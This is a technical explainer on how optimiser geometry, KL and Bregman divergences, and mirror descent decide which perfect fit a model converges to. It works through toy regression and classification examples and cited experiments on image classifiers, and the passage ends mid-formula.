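# How optimiser geometry and choice of divergence shape what AI systems learn

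## Background: how an optimiser measures distance

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that training can change. Well-known optimisers include stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon. Even with the same model, data and measure of error, these three move the parameters in different directions because each measures the length of a move differently. Researchers call this way of measuring length the optimiser's geometry.

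The training objective, the quantity that training tries to lower, often includes another measure of distance. Developers who fine-tune a language model commonly add a term that grows as the model's answers drift from those of an earlier version. Both this term and the optimiser's own measure of distance can change the trained model, but they do so through different mechanisms. It is easy to confuse them with each other, or to confuse either one with the question of where the training examples came from.

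### Loss, gradient and step size

A loss function $f(w)$ takes a setting $w$ of the parameters and returns a number for how badly the model fits its training examples, usually an average over them. The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent goes the other way, over and over:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla f(w_k).$$

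The number $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate. The ICML tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) explains the trade-off in choosing it in terms of $L$, an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change from point to point. Any step size below $2/L$ lowers the loss at every step. A larger step size may overshoot and increase the loss, while one far below $2/L$ makes progress slow.

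The tutorial gives the example of a bowl-shaped loss with curvatures of 100, 90, 10 and 1 in four directions. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error in each direction by $1 - \eta \times \text{curvature}$. With $\eta = 1/100$, the error in the steepest direction vanishes in one step, while the error in the flattest shrinks by only 1% per step, so about 37% remains after 100 steps. A larger step size speeds up progress in the flattest direction, but above $1/50$ the steepest direction diverges. This is the classical reason for changing how distance is measured. If movement along the flat direction counted as shorter, the same step would go further there.

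### A step as linear loss plus distance

The formula for gradient descent hides a notion of distance, which a short derivation brings out. Write $g$ for the gradient at the current parameters $w_k$. It supplies a linear estimate of the loss at any nearby point $u$, namely $f(w_k) + g^\top (u - w_k)$. A slope has no lowest point, so minimising this estimate alone would send $u$ off to infinity, well outside the region where the estimate is any good. The remedy is to charge for distance:

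$$w_{k+1} = \arg\min_u \left[ f(w_k) + g^\top (u - w_k) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert u - w_k\rVert_2^2 \right].$$

The last term is the squared Euclidean distance between $u$ and $w_k$, weighted so that a smaller step size $\eta$ penalises distance more. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g + (u - w_k)/\eta = 0$, so $u = w_k - \eta g$, which is gradient descent.

Grosse (2021) derives the same formula in *Chapter 3*, a set of lecture notes on metrics in neural-network training. The derivation starts from an idealised method that minimises the true loss plus the distance penalty. This is generally as hard as minimising the loss alone, which is the special case where the penalty is zero, so the practical version replaces the true loss with the linear estimate. Trust-region methods are similar, but they replace the penalty with a hard limit and look for the lowest loss within a set distance of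 the current point. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), every such limit corresponds to some penalty weight.

Nothing in the derivation needs the distance to be Euclidean. Let $\rho(u, w_k)$ stand for any measure of how far $u$ is from $w_k$, drop the constant $f(w_k)$, and the general step is

$$w_{k+1} = \arg\min_u \left[ g^\top u + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\rho(u, w_k) \right].$$

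A different $\rho$ gives a different algorithm. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that Adam takes this form when its running averages are turned off, and *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) introduces Muon through the same formula.

One way to build $\rho$ is from a norm, which assigns every vector a length that doesn't depend on where the vector starts. For the move (3, 4), the Euclidean norm gives 5, the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the sizes of the entries) gives 7, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the size of the largest entry) gives 4. Steepest descent in a norm means taking the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length in that norm. Bernstein and Newhouse split this step into a direction, which is the unit-length vector that lines up best with the downhill slope, and a size, which grows with the gradient. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, once one entry moves,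 the others can move just as far without adding to the length, so all entries move by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient affect the direction. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, moving any entry adds to the length, so the step moves only the entry with the steepest slope.

A metric is a rule for measuring the length of a small change in the parameters, and the rule may differ from point to point. Here it takes the form of a matrix $G$ that gives a move $v$ the squared length $v^\top G v$, positive for every move except no move at all. Putting half that squared length in place of $\rho$ turns the step into

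$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, G^{-1} g.$$

The matrix that multiplies the gradient, here $G^{-1}$, is called the preconditioner. It shortens steps in directions where $G$ counts a given move as long. In the four-direction bowl, a $G$ with 100, 90, 10 and 1 on its diagonal compensates exactly for the curvature, so a single step with $\eta = 1$ reaches the minimum. Natural gradient descent uses a metric of this type, the Fisher metric, which measures a move by how much it changes the model's predictions.

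A divergence is a looser thing. It measures how far one point or probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two coincide, but it need not give the same answer in both directions. The one that turns up most often in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over outcomes drawn from $p$. Let $p$ be a fair coin and $q$ a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In natural logarithms,

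$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

The fair coin lands tails half the time, but $q$ gives tails almost no probability, so this mismatch has a large effect on an average over the fair coin's tosses. It has little effect on an average over the biased coin's tosses, which almost never land tails. As $q$'s probability of tails shrinks to zero, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ grows without limit, while $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ levels off at about 0.69.

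The two directions of the KL are nearly equal when the distributions are close. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, both are about 0.0002. The direction therefore hardly matters when the KL measures a tiny step, but it can matter a great deal in an objective that compares a model with a distant target, where the two directions push towards different behaviour. Grosse also points out that KL depends only on the distributions, however they are parameterised. Euclidean distance between parameter settings can change with the parameterisation.

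### Many perfect fits

Large neural networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters that many different settings fit the training data perfectly. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) note in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* that such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels without error, yet they predict new cases well when trained on real data. Fitting the data therefore can't fully explain what they learn.

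The smallest useful example comes from Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. A model has two parameters and predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. It has one training point, $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 1$, and its loss is the squared error $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 1)^2$. Every $w$ with

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$$

brings that loss to zero. The settings (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 1) all qualify, along with the rest of an infinite line. They agree perfectly on the training point. At the new input (2, 1) they predict 2, 0.5 and −1.

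If an optimiser starts at (0, 0), its first gradient is (−2, −4). The gradient remains a multiple of (1, 2) throughout the run because that is the only input in the data. For each choice of distance, the optimiser therefore moves in one constant direction, and if the step sizes are small enough to converge, it ends where that direction meets the line of perfect fits.

| Distance that prices the step | Direction of travel | Perfect fit reached | Prediction at (2, 1) |
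|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | (1, 2) | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.80 |
| Metric with 4 and 1 on the diagonal | (1, 8) | (0.06, 0.47) | 0.59 |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | (0, 1) | (0.00, 0.50) | 0.50 |

The data, loss and starting point are the same in every row, and the final loss is always zero. Only the measure of distance differs, yet the four models give different predictions for an input outside the training data. This is called implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular solution among the many that fit equally well.

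The paths are straight because there is only one training point. With several, the gradient can change direction during training, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that under some norms the endpoint then also depends on the step size. For one family of divergences, they prove a theorem that identifies the endpoint exactly. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) notes that most theory of implicit bias assumes a gradient computed over the full dataset, whereas real training estimates it from small random batches.

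### Speed and solution

If a loss has exactly one minimum and the optimiser reaches it, the choice of distance can affect only how long that takes. In the four-direction bowl, for example, plain gradient descent is slow and the preconditioned version needs one step, but both converge to the same point. When a loss has many minima, the choice can also affect which one the optimiser reaches.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, draw the same contrast but put the boundary between convex losses, where they say the optimiser affects only speed, and non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Taken literally, this is slightly wrong, because the one-point loss above is convex and the table shows four different solutions to it. What matters is whether the minimum is unique. Their larger claim, that optimisers can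 lead neural networks to different kinds of solution, doesn't depend on this distinction, because neural networks typically have surplus parameters, like the toy model, and their losses typically have separate valleys as well.

The claim that preconditioning changes only speed assumes that training runs to the end. If training stops early, a difference in speed also changes the resulting model. In the bowl example, after 100 plain gradient steps, the model is still 37% short of the minimum along the flattest direction, so it differs from the one that preconditioning would have produced.

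Gerbelot and colleagues roughly rank geometry against other influences on what a model learns, based on examples such as linear networks and matrix completion. They put the architecture first because it determines how parameters translate into functions. The geometry of the search comes second, and choices like initialisation, batch size and step size come last. This ranking is a judgement from models simple enough to analyse, and the order may not hold for large language models.

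### Three places where a choice enters

A choice of distance or distribution can affect training through the penalty on the size of each update, a term in the objective, or the source of the data.

The penalty on a step depends on its distance from the current parameters, so it is zero when the model stops moving. For every norm and metric above, the step is zero exactly when the gradient is zero, so changing the geometry doesn't change the set of points where the model can stop. It does change the path the model takes, which may change the point where it ends up.

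A divergence in the objective behaves differently because it measures distance from a fixed reference model, so it still affects where the model settles. For example, the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is $\lambda$ times the squared distance from a reference model at (0, 0). Adding it to the one-point loss reduces the line of minima to a single point, $(1, 2)/(5 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, that point is about (0.17, 0.33), which predicts 0.83 on the training point instead of 1. With suitable step sizes, all four methods in the table now converge to it. The penalty has changed which solution is best, and the geometry again affects only speed.

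Changing the data also changes the problem, because the loss is an average over the training examples. If the toy model has a second training point, $x = (2, 1)$ with $y = 1$, only $(1/3, 1/3)$ fits both points, and all four methods again give the same answer.

In practice, KL is the main cause of confusion because the same formula can measure the size of an update step or keep the model close to a reference, and its direction can also affect where the training data comes from. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$ is an average over the model's own outputs, so the direct way to estimate it is to sample from the current model. Researchers call these samples on-policy data. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$ is an average over the target's outputs, so a fixed set of example answers is enough, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to imitate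 such a set. An experimenter who reverses the direction of the KL may therefore change both the objective and the data, and then can't tell which change made the difference.

*RL's Razor* (2025) studies why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of its earlier ability than SFT does, and partly separates the effect of on-policy data from that of learning from wrong answers. It compares two methods that use on-policy data with two that use fixed data, and one method in each pair also learns from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached the same performance on the new task as the fixed-data methods, with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, so learning from wrong answers was not the deciding factor. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting mainly to on-policy data, rather than to other parts of the algorithm such as the KL term.

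In on-policy training, the optimiser's geometry can also change the training data. A different geometry takes the model along a different path, and the models along that path generate different examples.

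## Mirror descent: the divergence selects the solution

The endpoints in the one-point example were easy to find because each optimiser moved in a single direction. With more data, predicting the endpoint takes a general rule, and one exists for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983. Mirror descent is gradient descent with a Bregman divergence in place of squared Euclidean distance as the penalty on each step.

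### Potential, divergence and update

The starting point is a function $\psi(w)$ of the parameters, called the potential. It has to be differentiable and strictly convex, so that its graph lies above every tangent plane and touches it at a single point. The Bregman divergence is the height of that gap. It compares the potential at $u$ with the tangent plane drawn at $w$:

$$D_\psi(u, w) = \psi(u) - \psi(w) - \nabla\psi(w)^\top (u - w).$$

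The divergence is zero when $u = w$ and positive otherwise. For $\psi(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ it equals $\tfrac12\lVert u - w\rVert_2^2$, the familiar Euclidean cost. The entropy potential $\psi(w) = \sum_j (w_j \log w_j - w_j)$, which only accepts positive weights, gives

$$D_\psi(u, w) = \sum_j \left( u_j \log\frac{u_j}{w_j} - u_j + w_j \right).$$

This is the KL divergence, extended to positive numbers that need not sum to one.

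Using $D_\psi$ as the cost $\rho$ in the general step gives mirror descent:

$$w_{k+1} = \arg\min_u \left[ g^\top u + \frac{1}{\eta} D_\psi(u, w_k) \right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero turns this into

$$\nabla\psi(w_{k+1}) = \nabla\psi(w_k) - \eta\, g.$$

This is an ordinary gradient step, except that it acts on $\nabla\psi(w)$ instead of $w$. The entries of $\nabla\psi(w)$ are the dual variables, and $w$ is the primal variable. Because $\psi$ is strictly convex, no two settings of $w$ share the same dual variables, so the algorithm can recover $w$ from them after each step.

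For the Euclidean potential, $\nabla\psi(w) = w$ and the update is gradient descent. For the entropy potential, $\nabla\psi(w) = \log w$, entry by entry. Subtracting from a logarithm means multiplying the number itself, so each weight changes by a factor:

$$w_{k+1,j} = w_{k,j}\, e^{-\eta g_j}.$$

This algorithm is exponentiated gradient descent. Weights that start positive stay positive, however large the step.

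### Why the limit is the nearest perfect fit

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, when mirror descent on a linear model converges to a perfect fit, it converges to the one with the smallest Bregman divergence from the starting point:

$$w_\infty = \arg\min_{u\,:\,u^\top x_n = y_n \text{ for all } n} D_\psi(u, w_0).$$

The proof begins with the gradient. A linear model predicts $w^\top x$, and its loss is a sum of terms $\ell(w^\top x_n, y_n)$ over the training examples. The chain rule gives

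$$\nabla f(w) = \sum_n \ell'(w^\top x_n, y_n)\, x_n,$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss in the prediction. Whatever $w$ is, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs.

Each mirror descent step adds a multiple of the gradient to the dual variables. After any number of steps, the total change is therefore also a weighted sum of inputs:

$$\nabla\psi(w_k) - \nabla\psi(w_0) = \sum_n c_n x_n.$$

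With a million parameters and a thousand examples, the dual variables can move in at most a thousand independent directions. The weights generally follow a curved path because the map from dual to primal variables is usually nonlinear.

Now suppose the run converges to a perfect fit $w_\infty$, and let $u$ be any other perfect fit. Writing out the three divergences from the definition and cancelling terms gives

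$$D_\psi(u, w_0) = D_\psi(u, w_\infty) + D_\psi(w_\infty, w_0) + \big(\nabla\psi(w_\infty) - \nabla\psi(w_0)\big)^\top (u - w_\infty).$$

The bracket in the last term is a weighted sum of inputs. Each input $x_n$ contributes a multiple of $x_n^\top u - x_n^\top w_\infty = y_n - y_n = 0$, so the whole term vanishes. What remains is a version of Pythagoras's theorem:

$$D_\psi(u, w_0) = D_\psi(u, w_\infty) + D_\psi(w_\infty, w_0).$$

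Since $D_\psi(u, w_\infty)$ is positive, $u$ is further from the start than $w_\infty$. Gunasekar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking the standard optimality conditions for a constrained minimum.

The argument requires a model that is linear in its parameters and can fit the data perfectly. The loss on each example must also reach its minimum at exactly one finite prediction, as the squared error does. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this last condition does not hold, using the hinge loss, a classification loss that is zero for every score above 1. On three training points, gradient descent from $(-1, -2, -3)$ ends at $(1, 2, 1)$ with a step size of 2 and at $(2, 1, 3)$ with a step size of 3. Both solutions have zero loss but give different scores on the training points,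 so the cancellation above fails.

Gunasekar and colleagues also assume that the potential is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above a positive constant. The entropy potential satisfies this only on bounded regions, because its curvature $1/w_j$ falls towards zero as the weight $w_j$ grows. The proof above still works for this potential whenever the limit is finite and has positive weights.

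The theorem assumes convergence. Azizan and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, proved convergence for linear models when the step size $\eta$ is small enough that $\psi - \eta L_n$ is convex for the loss $L_n$ on each example. For gradient descent on the one-point loss $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 1)^2$, this means $\eta \le 0.1$.

### The one-point example from (1, 1)

Take the same training point, $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 1$, and start both algorithms at $w_0 = (1, 1)$, where the model predicts 3. Gradient descent can only add multiples of $(1, 2)$ to the weights, so its limit has the form $(1 + c,\ 1 + 2c)$. Fitting the point requires

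$$(1 + c) + 2(1 + 2c) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -0.4,$$

and gradient descent ends at $(0.6, 0.2)$.

Exponentiated gradient descent adds multiples of $(1, 2)$ to the logarithms of the weights, which start at $(0, 0)$. Its limit therefore has logarithms $(c, 2c)$. With $r = e^c$, the weights are $(r, r^2)$, and fitting the point requires

$$r + 2r^2 = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (2r - 1)(r + 1) = 0.$$

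Since $r$ is positive, $r = 0.5$ and the limit is $(0.5, 0.25)$. Measuring both endpoints in both ways confirms the theorem:

| Perfect fit | Half squared Euclidean distance from (1, 1) | Entropy divergence from (1, 1) | Prediction at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: (0.6, 0.2) | 0.400 | 0.572 | 1.40 |
| Exponentiated gradient: (0.5, 0.25) | 0.406 | 0.557 | 1.25 |

Each algorithm's endpoint is closer than the other's when distance is calculated with that algorithm's own measure. The margins are small, but the predictions at the new input differ by 0.15.

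The starting point matters at least as much here, so knowing the potential alone isn't enough to predict the solution. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ reached $(0.2, 0.4)$ and predicted 0.80, so moving the start changed its prediction by 0.60. Exponentiated gradient descent is also sensitive to the start, and from $(0.0001, 0.0001)$ it ends near $(0.007, 0.496)$, almost the sparse solution $(0, 0.5)$ that steepest descent in the $\ell_1$ norm found.

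When mirror descent starts at the minimum of the potential, $\nabla\psi(w_0) = 0$ and $D_\psi(u, w_0)$ reduces to $\psi(u) - \psi(w_0)$. Mirror descent then finds the perfect fit with the lowest potential. The run in the table is an example, since it starts at $(1, 1)$, where the entropy potential has its minimum. For gradient descent, the potential has its minimum at zero, and starting there leads to the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

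### What can change without moving the limit

The proof never uses the value of the step size. A different schedule changes the coefficients $c_n$ along the way, but the dual variables remain in the span of the data, and only one perfect fit has its dual variables there. As long as the run converges to a perfect fit, it must be that one. In the limit of tiny steps, mirror descent becomes a smooth path called mirror flow:

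$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla^2\psi(w)^{-1}\,\nabla f(w).$$

*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) points out that multiplying the right-hand side by a positive number that varies over time changes only the flow's speed, not its path or endpoint.

Mini-batches change the path because their gradients come from a random subset of the examples and so point in a different direction from the full gradient. But each gradient is still a weighted sum of training inputs, so the dual variables stay in the same span, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit is unchanged.

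Momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the current one, is harmless in one form and harmful in another. Dual momentum carries over part of the last change in the dual variables:

$$\nabla\psi(w_{k+1}) = \nabla\psi(w_k) + \beta\big[\nabla\psi(w_k) - \nabla\psi(w_{k-1})\big] - \eta g.$$

The extra term is itself a sum of inputs, so nothing leaves the span. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the limit is unchanged for runs that start at the minimum of the potential. Primal momentum carries over part of the last change in the weights, and only then translates to dual variables:

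$$\nabla\psi(w_{k+1}) = \nabla\psi\big(w_k + \beta(w_k - w_{k-1})\big) - \eta g.$$

For the entropy potential, this takes the logarithm of a sum, and the result generally isn't in the span. In the one-point example, the first gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(4, 8)$. A step of size 0.05 gives logarithms $(-0.2, -0.4)$ and weights $(0.819, 0.670)$. Dual momentum with $\beta = 0.5$ would shift the logarithms to $(-0.3, -0.6)$, still in the ratio 1 to 2. Primal momentum with the same $\beta$ would shift the weights to $(0.728, 0.505)$, whose logarithms are $(-0.317, -0.682)$. These are not in the ratio 1 to 2, and adding multiples of $(1, 2)$ to them in later steps can't correct the error. If momentum acts only in this one step, the run ends at about $(0.508, 0.246)$ and predicts 1.26 instead of 1.25. The error, and therefore the endpoint, depends on both $\beta$ and the step size.

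The two kinds of momentum are identical for gradient descent because its primal and dual variables are the same. Natural gradient descent with finite steps can leave the span in a similar way, and steepest descent in a general norm has no comparable guarantee.

### Probabilities and maximum entropy

The theorem also covers weights that must satisfy linear equations, provided that some perfect fit satisfies those equations. The most useful case is weights that must sum to one, such as probabilities. Exponentiated gradient descent then multiplies each weight by its factor and rescales them all to sum to one. Gunasekar and colleagues show that when this method starts from equal weights, it converges to the perfect fit with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one.

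Suppose three outcomes have values 1, 2 and 3, and the only training fact is that their average is 2.8. If the probabilities start equal, training can change their logarithms only by a multiple of $(1, 2, 3)$ plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities are therefore proportional to $1$, $r$ and $r^2$ for some positive $r$. An average of 2.8 requires $r^2 - 4r - 9 = 0$, so $r \approx 5.61$ and the probabilities are about 0.03, 0.15 and 0.83.

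Gradient descent that enforces only the sum instead moves from $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ along $(-1, 0, 1)$ and stops at about $(-0.07, 0.33, 0.73)$. This solution also sums to one and averages 2.8, but it contains a negative probability. The entropy potential prevents negative probabilities without an extra constraint.

### Classification: a direction instead of a point

The logistic and exponential losses usually used to train classifiers never reach zero. If a linear rule separates the training examples, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further, so the weights grow without limit during training and there is no closest perfect fit for them to converge to. But a linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, and that direction can converge.

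Sun and colleagues determined the direction for mirror descent with homogeneous potentials. A potential is homogeneous if scaling all the weights by a positive number multiplies it by a fixed power of that number, as with $\psi(w) = \tfrac1q \sum_j |w_j|^q$ for $q > 1$. For linearly separable data and sufficiently small steps, the weights converge in direction to the solution of

$$\max_{\psi(w) \le 1}\ \min_n\ y_n\, w^\top x_n,$$

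with labels $y_n = \pm 1$. This is the largest margin, the smallest score by which the classifier gets its training examples right, when the potential sets the limit on the size of the weights. The result holds from any starting point. According to Sun and colleagues, gradient descent had until then been the only first-order method known to have an implicit bias independent of step size in both regression and classification.

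Suppose the only training example is $x = (1, 2)$, with label $+1$. The dual variable for weight $j$ is $|w_j|^{q-1}$ with the sign of $w_j$, and training adds an ever larger multiple of $x_j$ to it. The contribution of the starting point therefore becomes negligible, and the ratio $w_1 : w_2$ approaches $1 : 2^{1/(q-1)}$. The weights point along $(1, 2)$ when $q = 2$ and along about $(1, 1.08)$ when $q = 10$. The new input $(3, -2)$ scores $3 - 4 = -1$ with $q = 2$ and about $3 - 2.16 = 0.84$ with $q = 10$, so the two classifiers give it opposite labels.

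Convergence to this direction can be very slow. With a fixed step size, Sun and colleagues prove a rate that is poly-logarithmic in the number of steps $T$. If the error falls like $1/\log T$, halving it requires squaring $T$, so a practical run with a fixed step size may stop well before its direction has settled. They prove a faster, polynomial rate for a variant that normalises its steps, under further assumptions on the potential.

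Pesme and colleagues later extended the result to potentials that are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea from linear classifiers to networks in which scaling all the parameters by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. It finds a mirror-flow counterpart of the margin that gradient descent maximises in these networks, and shows that the choice of potential also changes the features they learn. It adds that mirror flow can arise when gradient flow trains a reparameterised model, so the same bias can appear without a change of optimiser.

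### Stochastic mirror descent on deep networks

The theorem for regression relies on gradients that always lie in the span of the same inputs. In a deep network the gradient's possible directions change with the weights, so the proof breaks down. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, recover an approximate version by tracking the divergence from the current weights to a perfect fit $u$. If $L$ is the loss on the example in use at step $k$, then

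$$D_\psi(u, w_k) - D_\psi(u, w_{k+1}) = D_{\psi - \eta L}(w_{k+1}, w_k) + \eta L(w_{k+1}) + \eta D_L(u, w_k).$$

Here $D_L$ and $D_{\psi - \eta L}$ are the Bregman formula applied to $L$ and $\psi - \eta L$ instead of $\psi$. In a linear model, the right-hand side is the same for every perfect fit $u$. Each step therefore brings the weights closer to every perfect fit by the same amount, so they end up at the one that was nearest at the start.

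In a nonlinear model, $D_L(u, w_k)$ does depend on $u$ and can be negative. Azizan and colleagues assume that the run starts within a small divergence $\varepsilon$ of a perfect fit, in a region where $D_L$ isn't negative and the model's first and second derivatives are bounded. With a small enough fixed step size, stochastic mirror descent then converges to a perfect fit. The divergence between that fit and the one nearest the starting point shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. Azizan and colleagues defend the assumption by citing arguments that random starting points in highly overparameterised networks tend to be near a solution. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, call it a strong assumption.

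Azizan and colleagues also tested the prediction on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used the potential $\tfrac1q\sum_j |w_j|^q$ with $q$ equal to 1.01, 2, 3 and 10. Setting $q=2$ gives ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while $q=1.01$ and $q=10$ stand in for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. They trained from eight random starting points with each potential, which gave 32 networks, all with zero training errors. They also trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from six starting points with each potential, which gave another 24.

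They then measured how far each network had moved, using all four divergences. These are the results for one starting point:

| Divergence | $\ell_1$ run | SGD run | $\ell_3$ run | $\ell_{10}$ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 141 | 9,190 | 41,000 | 234,000 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3,150 | 562 | 1,240 | 6,890 |
| $\ell_3$ | 43,100 | 107 | 53.5 | 185 |
| $\ell_{10}$ | $6.83 \times 10^{13}$ | 972 | $7.91 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.72 \times 10^{-8}$ |

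In each row, the run that used the matching potential has the smallest number, often by a wide margin. The same pattern held in every reported comparison, including those between starting points. For SGD, the distance from a starting point to its own endpoint was about 600, compared with about 2,800 to the endpoints of other runs. The comparison between starting points is a much easier test, because any optimiser that moves a network less than the gap between two random starts would pass it.

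Even the first comparison can't show that the endpoints are the nearest perfect fits, because it only ranks them against other trained networks. The theorem also applies only to a loss that reaches zero, while the experiments used cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, which doesn't reach zero at any finite weights. When training stopped, the networks classified every training image correctly, but their loss was still positive. The results support the theory as a description of what happens in practice, though they don't test the theorem directly.

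As the potentials would suggest, many weights stayed at or near zero under the $\ell_1$ potential, while almost none did under the $\ell_{10}$ potential. For a small change of a given size to a weight, the divergence is proportional to the curvature of the potential, $(q-1)|w|^{q-2}$. With $q = 10$, doubling a weight makes this divergence 256 times larger, so most of the change happens in small weights. With $q = 1.01$, halving a weight nearly doubles the divergence, so small weights tend to stay small.

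On MNIST, every potential gave a test accuracy of about 99% or higher. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_{10}$ networks consistently did best on new images, followed by SGD and then the sparse $\ell_1$ networks. In the journal version, Azizan and colleagues added $q = 8$ and $q = 14$, and $q = 14$ also consistently beat SGD. The ranking surprised them, since sparse models have a reputation for generalising well. The potentials needed very different step sizes ($10^{-2}$ for SGD and $10^{-9}$ for $\ell_{10}$), which could explain part of the gap. According to the theory, the step size doesn't affect the limit as long as it is small, but this is only approximately true for a deep network.

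Why one potential should generalise better than another is clearer in a simpler model. Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2022), in *The role of optimization geometry in single neuron learning*, study a single neuron, which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Their learning rule still moves the dual variables along the training inputs, and they show that with noiseless data it again picks the perfect fit with the least divergence from the start. For noisy data they prove an upper bound on the prediction error, which includes the term

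$$\sqrt{\frac{8 L^2 \nu^2\, \psi(\theta)}{\sigma}}.$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on the steepness of the nonlinear function, $\nu$ measures the noise, $\sigma$ is a lower limit on the potential's curvature, and $\theta$ is the true weight vector. The bound is tighter when the true weights have a low potential, though changing the potential can also change $\nu$ and $\sigma$. When the true answer was a sparse vector or a low-rank matrix, Boffi and colleagues got better results by matching the potential to the problem. For a network that classifies photographs, nobody knows the true weights or whether the idea of true weights applies, so people still choose the potential by trial and error.

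### When a wide network erases the difference

Liang and Montúfar found a setting in which changing the potential makes no difference to the learned function. They study regression with squared error in a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, trained by mirror flow. Their potentials have the form

$$\Phi(\theta) = \sum_k \phi(\theta_k - \hat\theta_k),$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ is the starting value of parameter $k$. The function $\phi$ must have a continuous second derivative that is positive everywhere. The conditions allow $\phi(x) = x^2$, which gives gradient flow, as well as $\cosh(x)$ and the hypentropy function, a smooth relative of the entropy potential that accepts negative weights.

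For a sufficiently wide network with the standard ReLU activation, they prove that, with high probability over the random start, no parameter moves by more than a constant times $1/\sqrt n$. The training error still falls to zero because many tiny changes add up. As $n$ grows, the trained network's prediction at any given input approaches the prediction gradient flow would have produced from the same start.

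This happens because every smooth potential is approximately quadratic over short distances. The divergence for $\cosh$, measured from the starting value, is $\cosh(x) - 1$. At $x = 0.01$ it differs from $x^2/2$ by less than one part in 100,000, while at $x = 3$ it is about twice as large. Because the formula centres $\phi$ on each parameter's starting value, all the parameters also have the same curvature $\phi''(0)$ at the start. For small moves, the total divergence is therefore approximately squared Euclidean distance, up to a constant factor.

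Small parameter changes alone would not be enough. If the curvature at the start differed between parameters, mirror flow would behave like gradient descent with a non-Euclidean metric and could still reach a different solution. The result therefore doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 experiments, even setting aside the depth of ResNet-18, because the potentials in those experiments were centred on zero and gave large and small weights different curvatures. Recentring the potentials wouldn't make the theorem apply either, since the curvature at the centre would be zero for $q = 3$ and $q = 10$ and infinite for $q = 1.01$.

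The theorem also doesn't cover the entropy potential $x \log x - x$, so its effect in a wide network remains open. The curvature of the hypentropy function, $1/\sqrt{x^2 + \beta^2}$, approaches that of the entropy potential as its parameter $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Liang and Montúfar think this gives some insight into the entropy case, but it isn't a proof.

The equivalence does fail for what they call scaled potentials, which stretch the parameters by the width of the network before applying the potential, as in $\Phi(n\theta)$. The parameters still barely move, but the stretching keeps them from staying in the region where the potential looks quadratic. For networks with a single input and an absolute-value activation, Liang and Montúfar show that the change $g$ in the learned function minimises

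$$\int D_\phi\!\left(\frac{g''(x)}{p(x)},\, 0\right) p(x)\,dx$$

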